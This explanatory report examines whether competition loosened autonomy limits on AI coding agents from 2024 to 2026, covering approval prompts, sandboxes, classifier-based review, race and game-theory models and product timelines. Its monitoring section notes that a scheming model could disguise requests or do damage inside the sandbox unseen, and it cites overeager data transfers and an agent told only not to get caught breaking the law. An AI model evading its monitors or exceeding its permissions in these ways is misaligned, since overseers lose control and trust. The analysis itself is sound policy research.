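# Competitive pressure and the loosening of autonomy limits on AI agents

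## What an autonomy limit is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, for example to run code or send messages. An autonomy limit is a deliberate restriction on how long, how widely or with how little human approval an agent may act. Much of the evidence about these limits comes from programmers, who were early to use agents in large numbers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models. The limits on coding agents loosened considerably between 2024 and 2026, and competition between the companies that sell these agents is one of several possible explanations.

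### One task, done twice

A small web shop, for example, might have an outdated payment library. Upgrading it breaks about thirty tests, and somebody has to fix the code until they pass.

Per-action approval is a setting in which an agent must get a person's consent before each command or file change. For example, a programmer might give a coding agent a job at ten in the morning. The agent reads the project, proposes a change to one file and waits for the programmer to approve it. It then asks to run the tests, and later to download a helper package, waiting for approval each time. By noon the tests pass, after the programmer has answered about eighty prompts.

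In the second version, the programmer writes the same request at six in the evening, adds that every test must pass, and goes home. The agent works on a remote machine with its own copy of the code. In the morning the programmer reviews the agent's pull request, or proposed code change, and accepts it or sends it back. This is called a background run, because the agent works unattended and a person reviews only the result.

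A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by a person. A session is a group of turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's study, counts turns in much the same way, ending each one at the next human input. The morning session contains many turns if the programmer keeps giving input, while the overnight run may be a single long turn.

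The resulting code may be identical, but the programmer has a say at different points. In the morning, the programmer sees the name of the helper package before it is downloaded. Overnight, the download is checked against a rule written beforehand, reviewed by a second AI model, or not checked at all.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's scale, calls the morning version "supervised action" and describes it as the default for most people. The overnight version is close to his "goal-driven autonomy", where the agent stops only when it meets a condition that a machine can check. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by who controls the program. At their top level a model writes and runs new code, which the web shop's agent does in both versions, so their scale does not clearly separate the two.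 The legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, define agents as systems that act with only limited human oversight, so the morning version hardly counts as an agent. Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together. That fits the example best, since both versions use the same model.

### Kinds of limit, and who sets them

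| Kind of limit | What it would mean for the web shop |
|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The programmer consents to every edit and command |
| Restricted permissions and network access | The agent can write only in the shop's code folder and cannot reach the internet |
| Cap on run time or number of runs | The agent stops after two hours, or may start only three runs a night |
| Cap on task length | The team hands over only jobs that would take a person half a day or less |
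| Human choice of direction | A person decides to upgrade the library, and the agent does not pick its own next project |

Approval and permissions are separate limits, though they are easy to confuse because products tend to offer them in one menu. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, distinguishes the two. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits what the agent can access, typically to the current project folder, with the network off by default. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. An agent could therefore be confined to a tight sandbox and never have to ask, or have access to the whole machine and have to ask at every step. OpenAI's "full access" setting removes both the sandbox and the approval requirement.

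A product's developer decides its default behavior. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for approval by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Since August 2026, Anthropic has moved the default, plan by plan, to "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic also keeps some controls to itself. According to its documentation, it can switch auto mode off from its own servers, and users cannot change the rule that returns an interactive session to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total.

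Employers set limits by policy. An administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. Where an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions still start in manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. Within those limits, users set their own, often with a keystroke during a session.

OpenAI (2026) describes rules for its internal use of Codex that employees cannot override. The published configuration permits only sandboxed modes, so employees cannot give the agent full access. The agent also needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar web domain.

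Who controls an autonomy limit matters because competition affects each party differently. A seller may lose customers if its default setting annoys them. An employer may lose output if its policy is strict, and a laboratory could lose both customers and output.

### Run time, task length and consent

People often confuse how long an agent runs, how long the same task would take a person, and how much approval the agent needs. The web shop job might take the agent fifty minutes and a programmer new to the project five hours, and it might require eighty approvals or none.

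A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes how it calculates this on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks, largely in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. METR (2026) estimated this length at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and later models score higher.

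A time horizon is measured by how long a task takes people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a model working at five times human speed would finish a five-hour task in an hour. A long run can also be made up of short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and an agent that works through thirty unrelated broken tests overnight is doing something similar. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile about 42 minutes, at a time when the best-known horizon figure was near five hours. The company warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since the horizon measures difficulty under test conditions and turn length measures elapsed time in real use.

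People also can't use the horizon to judge which tasks they can safely hand over. A 50% success rate is poor for most work, and success varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR adds that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

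Consent can change while the other two quantities stay the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review instead passes such requests to a separate agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. The work was the same, but only three requests ended with a question to the user.

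A cap on one quantity may do little to limit others. A cap on run time also loosens as models get faster, even if nobody changes the rule. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version, so an agent using it can do far more work within a one-hour cap.

### Erosion and substitution

Erosion means weakening a limit without replacing it with something equally protective. Substitution means replacing a limit with a different safeguard meant to protect at least as well. Telling them apart requires checking whether someone removed the old limit and whether whatever replaced it protects as well.

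One autonomy limit clearly eroded when OpenAI staff grew tired of approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority had written a standing rule that let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python" outside the sandbox. A Python command can do nearly anything, so the limit still existed but restricted little in practice, and nothing replaced it.

Auto mode in Claude Code is harder to categorize because Anthropic replaced per-action approval with a classifier as the default, but users can still turn approval back on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command during an ordinary session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about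 5% after fifty or more prompts.

By those numbers, the change is a substitution and an improvement. But the numbers come from the company that wanted to make the change, and the testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk, which may have made them careless. By August, real users approved 97% of prompts. That is consistent with people clicking without reading, but most prompts are harmless, so a careful reader would approve most of them too.

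The trial compares the classifier with people as they actually behave, and by that standard per-action approval had already weakened before Anthropic removed it. An attentive reviewer might do better than the classifier, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Actual behaviour is probably the right comparison for a company with many ordinary users, but a small research team that reads every prompt could lose protection by switching to the classifier.

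The verdict depends on the threat as well. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers. It refused 99.3% of attacks by prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trębacz and colleagues do not offer it as protection against scheming, meaning a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could word a request so that it looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. (A person pressing a key might well miss it too.)

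According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Those questions are themselves a check, and a trial focused on dangerous commands does not measure the effect of Claude asking fewer questions.

### Three possible causes

Competition between sellers could loosen limits, because a company that keeps them fears losing customers to one that does not. User demand could also loosen them, because people dislike interruptions and would turn the limits down no matter who sold the agent. A third possibility is that models have improved, so each approval prompt prevents less harm than it used to.

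Companies seldom separate these reasons in their own accounts. Anthropic's August announcement mentions users' wish not to be interrupted and the long tasks that suit newer models such as Claude Opus 5. It also reports a commissioned test in which prompt injection never succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. The comparison shows that Anthropic had a rival in mind when it wrote the announcement, but not whether the rival influenced its decision.

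Timing is more informative, as are cases where one of the causes is absent. If better models were the cause, autonomy should jump when a new model arrives. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability is not the only cause. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may need weeks to find out what a new model can do. Auto mode also does not run on older models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that it requires some minimum capability.

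If users were driving the loosening of limits, we would expect them to loosen their own settings before the seller changes the default, and to do so even when no seller is competing for their business. The OpenAI staff with their Python rule are an example of the second, since no seller was competing for their business.

If competition were driving the change, sellers would loosen their limits soon after their rivals did, even without a new model or a change in what users ask for, and a seller without close rivals would keep its limits longer. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code* and had published an engineering account of it by 25 March 2026. OpenAI released Auto-review about a month later. That timing would be consistent with imitation, but equally consistent with the two companies responding separately to the same user fatigue, which both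 describe at length. Internal documents on why a company acted when it did would be stronger evidence than dates.

Demand and competition are also hard to separate in principle, because sellers compete for users who dislike prompts. It would help to know how fast a single seller, with the same users and models, would have loosened its limits.

### Alignment research assistants

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and an alignment research assistant is an AI system that does some or all of that work. The main reason to restrict one is that a flaw in its work, whether an honest mistake or the result of a hidden aim, could end up in the methods people use to find flaws in other AI systems. Restriction also reduces output. The output ratio measures this reduction by dividing the output of a less restricted agent by that of a restricted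 one on the same work. At a ratio of three, a team that keeps its limits gets a third of the output it could have had, and has to explain that to whoever funds the research.

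## Why competition is expected to remove limits

A commercial firm that restricts its agents gives up output, just as a research team does, and its customers can leave. Long before coding agents were a product, several writers explained why this should gradually remove restrictions. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, and some apply much better than others to a limit like per-action approval.

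### Systems that advise and systems that act

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work the way Google Maps does. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would work out the best action and then carry it out. He thought programmers could leave out the second step because they can nearly always separate it from the first.

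In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) argues that tool AIs would lose out to agent AIs for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. A rival system without the person does not have this limit. As the algorithm gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so the temptation to remove them grows.

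The web shop's library upgrade shows how this works for approval prompts. The supervised job took two hours. Suppose the agent worked for 50 minutes of that and waited for the programmer for the other 70. Without the prompts, it would finish 2.4 times as fast. If a new model works five times as fast, the supervised job takes 80 minutes and the unsupervised one takes ten, so removing the prompts makes the job eight times as fast. However, someone also has to review the finished code. If review adds half an hour to both versions, the speedup from removing the prompts is 1.9 times with the old model and 2.75 times with the new one, and it can never exceed about 3.3 times, however fast the agent works. With the new model, review takes 30 of the unsupervised job's 40 minutes, so a firm in a hurry would try to save time there next.

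Branwen also doubts that a person in the loop keeps adding much. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later the software did most of the playing and people picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Most of the testers in Anthropic's trial let the dangerous command through, which looks like a milder case of the same problem.

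The technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned by predicting human players' moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent should never perform worse than a tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The agent can do whatever a tool can do, because it can always choose to only give advice.

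That proviso matters because an extra option is harmless only to a system that uses it well. The technical argument applies less strongly to approval prompts than to Karnofsky's tools, because a coding agent that needs approval for each action still runs tests and learns from the results, only with pauses. The economic argument applies to approval prompts almost unchanged.

Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure will always be there. He also cites Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, accept that an AI that doesn't have to wait for people would have a speed advantage over closely supervised rivals. They consider high-frequency trading only a limited precedent, because trading algorithms choose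 from a narrow range of predefined actions.

Some routes to autonomy don't need competition. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, points out that a planning tool searching for the most effective plan would find that the tool itself is an unusually effective resource for its owner. Its best advice might then be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a set of online notes to a book on AI risk, says that AI laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and because their users want them, but it does not separate competition from user demand.

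### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

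A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The remaining variable, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system succeeds. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of size ε, which matters only in the one case out of n where the team would have won anyway, so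 it comes to ε/n. Setting gain equal to cost gives

s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. Above that, every team chooses full safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

The other two cases differ in what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. The leader chooses the highest safety level that still makes it unattractive for the runner-up to overtake by cutting its own safety, which is the margin divided by e. At maximum enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

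The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk here and nearly everywhere else in the model. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and halving it cuts the 60% in the table to 20%.

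The effect of information on safety surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Whether private or full knowledge is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters, and full knowledge can be safer when μ and enmity are both low. Companies that sell coding agents are fairly close to full knowledge, since they can read each other's benchmark scores and install each other's products.

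If s stands for the strictness of an autonomy limit, the model predicts that only a seller with a comfortable lead will keep strict limits. But the model fits the agent market only loosely. It has one prize and the race ends, while agent companies win and lose customers every month. It also counts only the winner's precautions, although any seller's agent can wreck somebody's files. Readers discussing the paper in the online thread *ai arms race* added that a system might have to be fairly safe to work in the real world at all, and that the model contains no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues mention other simplifications, such as assuming that enmity is equal between all teams and that teams jump straight to the equilibrium, when real teams would probably loosen their precautions gradually.

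### When firms underinvest in safety

Firms in most industries don't race to the bottom on safety, even where speed is valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use drug companies as an example in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept, but they argue that these forces are weaker in AI.

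Customers pay more for safety only if they can recognise it, and few buyers can judge a complex AI system. The company may not be able to judge it either, and an overconfident company will test too little. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A firm also can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Responsible development can also involve something like an autonomy limit, such as a cap on the speed of self-driving cars, which makes the cars safer but less useful.

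Askell and colleagues describe competition between companies as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them hold back, but each expects to do better by not holding back. A company is more likely to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same or would gain a lot if both did. It also helps if the company would lose little by being the only one to hold back, if it would gain little by exploiting its rival's restraint, and if everyone would suffer when nobody holds back.

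### Two firms and one market

In a hypothetical example that comes from none of these papers, two firms that use agents share a market worth V in proportion to their output. Each firm can keep an autonomy limit on its agents or drop it. Dropping the limit multiplies the firm's output by r, the output ratio, and exposes the firm to incidents with an expected cost of c.

If both firms keep the limit, each earns V/2. If only one drops it, that firm earns Vr/(r + 1) − c and its rival earns V/(r + 1). If both drop it, their outputs are equal again and each earns V/2 − c. These are the payoffs when V = 100, r = 2 and c = 10:

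| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the limit | 50 | 33.3 |
| Firm drops the limit | 56.7 | 40 |

Dropping the limit earns the firm 6.7 more whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and end up with 40 each, although they could have had 50. In general a firm gains by dropping the limit whenever

c < V(r − 1)/(2(r + 1)).

With V = 100, this threshold is 5.6 for an output ratio of 1.25, 16.7 for a ratio of 2, and 30 for a ratio of 4. It stays below 50 because a firm can gain at most the half of the market its rival holds.

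In this version, a firm's trust in its rival doesn't affect its choice, because it gains the same amount from dropping its limit whether or not the rival keeps its own. That trust matters if mutual restraint brings an extra benefit. Suppose customers would trust the whole industry more if both firms kept their limits, and that this is worth 10 to each firm. A firm should then keep its limit if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

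So far the firms have hurt only themselves. Now suppose that each firm without a limit also causes an expected loss of 25 to outsiders, such as people whose data its agent leaks. The firm's decision doesn't change, because it still compares its own cost of 10 with a gain of 16.7. But the total cost of both firms dropping the limit rises from 20 to 70, in a market worth 100. Any value customers get from the extra output should be counted against that cost. Each firm's net gain of 6.7 shouldn't be, because it is revenue from customers taken from the rival, minus the firm's own incident costs.

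### Testing the assumptions

The weakest assumption is probably that firms win customers in proportion to their output. A company that ships twice as many software features may not attract twice as many customers. If each firm's share depended on the square root of its output, the threshold at r = 2 would fall from 16.7 to 8.6, and with c = 10 both firms would keep their limits. At r = 4 the threshold would be 16.7, so with a large enough output ratio, both firms would still remove their limits even if customers responded less to output.

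Reliability may also attract buyers. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets for AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect buyers to want to know when an agent is likely to fail and how it has performed. They think some agents will become known as especially good for particular uses. If buyers valued the restricted firm's output 50% more than its rival's, the threshold at r = 2 would drop to 7.1. This depends on buyers being able to tell the difference, and Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to have trouble communicating how their agents fail. They also warn that adopting agents can make sense for each person but be bad for people collectively. Easily produced job applications, for instance, have flooded employers and made it harder to pick the right candidate.

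The example assumes a market of fixed size, which makes the outcome worse for the firms than it needs to be. If the extra output attracts new customers and the market grows by more than 20 when both firms drop their limits, each firm earns more than the original 50 even after paying for its incidents. Both firms would then be better off without the limits, and only the outsiders could object. Anyone who expects agents to expand the software market a great deal therefore has reason to doubt that two rivals trapped each other into dropping their limits.

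Liability directly changes c. If outside harm is 25 per firm and r = 2, courts would have to make each firm pay for a little over a quarter of that harm before it preferred to keep its limit. At r = 4 the share would be 80%, and if r exceeds about 5.7, even full liability would not be enough. A penalty strong enough for today's agents could therefore become too weak if the output ratio rises, with no change in the law.

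Competitors also meet more than once. Suppose each firm keeps its limit until the other drops its own, and then drops its limit permanently. At r = 2 and c = 10, a firm that drops its limit first gains 6.7 once and then loses 10 in every later period. Keeping the limit is more profitable if the firm values a dollar in the next period at 40 cents or more today. At r = 4, the threshold is 67 cents. Most firms value next quarter's revenue far more highly than that, so by this calculation restraint should be common.

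However, it depends on each firm noticing what the other has done. If the rival takes two periods to find out, the 40 cents becomes 63. Anyone can install a competitor's product and check its default settings, but how a laboratory uses agents internally is much harder to observe. There also has to be a next period. Askell and colleagues note that repeated play generally makes cooperation easier, but that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-time game. A firm that expects to be permanently ahead after the next model has little reason to fear retaliation.

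Tallinn and Ngo are more hopeful because the harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't try to do what its users want, could be large enough to reach everyone, including the competitors. In the two-firm example, this shared harm doesn't change a firm's choice in a single round, because keeping its own limit doesn't prevent its rival's incidents. But it makes restraint easier to sustain over time. If each firm's incidents also cost the other firm 10, the 40 cents falls to 25.

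Speed may be worth less than race arguments assume. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the first company into a market often does worse than a later one, which can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. They say they are analysing a pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, because the people who run and staff companies care about what their products do, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

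Tallinn and Ngo have a similar concern, taken from Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, that people race partly because they have heard there is a race. As an alternative to full autonomy, they propose AI delegates, which could carry out a task without human intervention but would have no goals beyond that task. Users would keep evaluating the delegates' behaviour, and developers would train later versions on those evaluations. This would give up approval of each action but keep a firm limit on scope. Tallinn and Ngo accept that a delegate would sometimes leave something useful undone because nobody had asked for it. A competitor could sell an agent that does it unasked, so the proposal also needs a defence against competitive pressure.

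### Selection without a decision

In the models described so far, somebody decides to cut safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the same result can happen without such a decision. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks applies them to AI systems that companies build, copy and sell.

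Autonomy limits fit the three conditions reasonably well. Products come with different limits, new versions keep most of the old settings, and companies copy whatever sells. Suppose two agents start with the same number of users, and the less restricted one's user base grows by 25% every quarter while the other's stays the same. After two years, the less restricted agent has 86% of the users, even if the other agent's company never changed its limits.

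Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to generally do better because they have more options. His example is an agent told never to break the law, competing with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second may seldom break the law, but it has an advantage when doing so is useful. He also describes how a company might come to drop its oversight of an agent. People check the agent's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company stops checking "in the name of efficiency". This could happen even at a firm with no competitors, since it only requires a wish to save money.

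He calls the traits that spread in this way selfish, meaning that they help a system propagate at the expense of people, whether or not the system intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs. A perfectly obedient coding agent could meet that standard, so the claim that selection favours selfish AI doesn't by itself imply that it favours unsafe AI.

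Selection can also favour safety, as one of Hendrycks's own examples suggests. Internet Explorer, Microsoft's old web browser, lost its users after it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to security threats. Such selection works against faults that customers notice and can trace to the product, but it does little about harm that is rare or falls on other people. An agent that deletes its user's files would probably lose customers quickly, while one that leaks a stranger's data might not.

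### From a possible cause to an actual one

Hendrycks offers a historical example from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built two decades later, learned by playing against itself and was much stronger and much harder to understand. He says that the field gave up control voluntarily because of the competition to build the most impressive models. The loss of transparency is real, but a laboratory with no rivals would also have had good reason to switch to a method that played better chess, so the example does not show that competition was the cause.

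The formal models also can't establish that competition removed a limit in any particular case. They show that, given certain payoffs, firms will drop limits that all of them would rather keep. But those payoffs are assumptions, and user demand or more capable AI models could remove the same limits even under a monopoly.

A sole seller has no rival to take customers from, so rivalry gives it no reason to drop a limit. In the two-firm example, adding a second seller raises the threshold from zero to 16.7 at r = 2. A third seller leaves the threshold for the first firm to drop its limit unchanged, and a fourth lowers it only to 15, because each firm has a smaller business to weigh against the same incident cost. In the race model, by contrast, more teams nearly always mean more danger. If rivalry drives sellers to drop limits, the example suggests that limits should loosen most when a monopoly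 ends and much less when a crowded market gains another seller.

Firms with a high c, such as banks and hospitals, should keep their limits longest, but that pattern would appear with or without competition. To separate the causes, researchers need to measure how many customers switch when one seller loosens a limit and another doesn't. They also need values for r, which they can estimate by experiment, and for c, which is harder to estimate because it depends largely on incidents that haven't happened yet.

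## From supervised sessions to background runs, 2024 to 2026

If rivalry loosened autonomy limits as these models predict, the release dates of companies' agents should show some trace of it. Most of these dates, and nearly all the claims about how long an agent can run, come from the companies' own announcements. The companies wrote those announcements to sell products, so the dates and default settings are more trustworthy than the performance claims.

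### The first background agents

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced its coding agent in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). Wu described a system that could carry out tasks involving thousands of decisions, using a command line, a code editor and a browser inside a sandbox. The user could work alongside Devin or hand over a task and review the result, which amounts to a background run. Devin resolved only 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. The previous best was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models given the files to edit. Cognition kept a waiting list, and Wu did not say how long runs lasted.

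Anthropic started more cautiously. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2025), who logs AI releases day by day, reported that Claude Code came out as a limited preview on 24 February 2025. In its launch announcement, which has the same title, Anthropic promised to keep the user "in the loop at every step". The company also reported that in early testing Claude Code finished in one pass some tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more.

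Then four companies launched background agents within eleven days. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, went first on 10 May 2025 with an early preview of agents that ran on remote machines. Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025) says its staff had found them useful for small fixes, investigations and first drafts of medium-sized pull requests. OpenAI followed on 16 May with a cloud version of Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says a task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes, and the user could not yet redirect the agent partway through. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, put a run at about eight to ten minutes.

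On 19 May 2025, GitHub released a coding agent for Copilot (GitHub, 2025). A developer could assign it an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, as they would to a colleague. Google opened its agent Jules to the public the next day. Korevec (2025), in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, suggested using it for jobs such as writing tests, fixing bugs and updating outdated packages, which would include the web shop's library upgrade.

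These companies gave up per-action approval for background runs, but most announced other limits at the same time. Codex had no internet access during a task and could use only packages the user had installed beforehand, so it could not have downloaded the web shop's helper package overnight. GitHub's agent could change only branches (separate working copies of the code) that it had created, and could reach only a list of trusted internet addresses. The developer who requested a pull request could not approve it, and automated build and deployment steps ran only after a person approved them. Jules showed its plan and reasoning before it changed anything, and the user could edit the plan.

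This looks more like replacing one safeguard with another than weakening safeguards overall. A sandbox without internet access probably prevents a data leak better than a tired programmer answering an eightieth prompt. It does much less to protect against a subtle flaw in the code, which a person now has only one chance to notice. OpenAI told users that it was still essential to review all the code by hand, and the replacement protects them only if they do.

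The companies loosened some of the new limits within weeks. On 3 June, eighteen days after launching Codex, OpenAI began letting users give it internet access during a task. GitHub's customers at first had to enable the Copilot agent in each repository, or code project, where they wanted it. A month later, GitHub (2025) made it available in all repositories by default for users who had access, to make it easier to get started.

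### Runs of a day or more

In the autumn of 2025, developers' claims about how long their models could work rose from minutes to more than a day. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had seen the model stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. The model launched on 29 September and, by Anthropic's account, built an entire application during such a run (Nolan 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*).

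Seven weeks later, OpenAI made a similar claim in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), reporting that the new model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. A long session fills a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI trained this model to use a technique it calls compaction. When the window is nearly full, Codex condenses the session's history, keeps the most important parts and continues with a fresh window, repeating this until it finishes the task.

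Neither company said what share of such runs succeeded. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI shared no details of the workloads and that its claim mirrored Anthropic's. Long runs were still rare in January 2026, when only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that hundreds of agents had built a web browser in a week without human intervention, and that it "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had separate roles as planners, workers and judges. A Cursor engineer told Goldman that he would not delete Chrome in favour of the new browser. Goldman adds that such runs are expensive and raise security concerns.

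Cursor turned this research into a product within weeks. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) lists customers' runs of 25, 30 and 36 hours, and one customer describes a 52-hour task that ended in a pull request with 151,000 lines of code. For each task, the agent proposes a plan, which the customer approves once, before work starts. Cursor explains that a slightly wrong assumption at the beginning of a long unsupervised task can make the whole result wrong.

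In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (April 2026) defines the category as agents that keep making progress over hours, days or weeks and pick up where they left off after a failure.

A port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows what long agent runs can now deliver. In July 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reported a port of 535,496 lines in 11 days, using about 50 agent workflows and one supervising engineer. The 11 days cover the whole project. If the workflows had run one at a time around the clock, each would have averaged a little over five hours, but they could have lasted longer if they ran in parallel.

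The port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,785 hours, or 45 working weeks, to read it all. The supervising engineer must therefore have relied mostly on tests and other automated checks. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so this account also comes from a company that sells coding agents.

### Routines and their daily caps

A person still had to start each of the background runs described so far. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic removed that step for some work by introducing routines (*Introducing routines in Claude Code*, 2026). A routine is a saved set of instructions that Claude Code carries out on a schedule, on a signal from another program or after an event on GitHub. One of Anthropic's example routines runs at 2 a.m. every day, picks the most important bug, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request.

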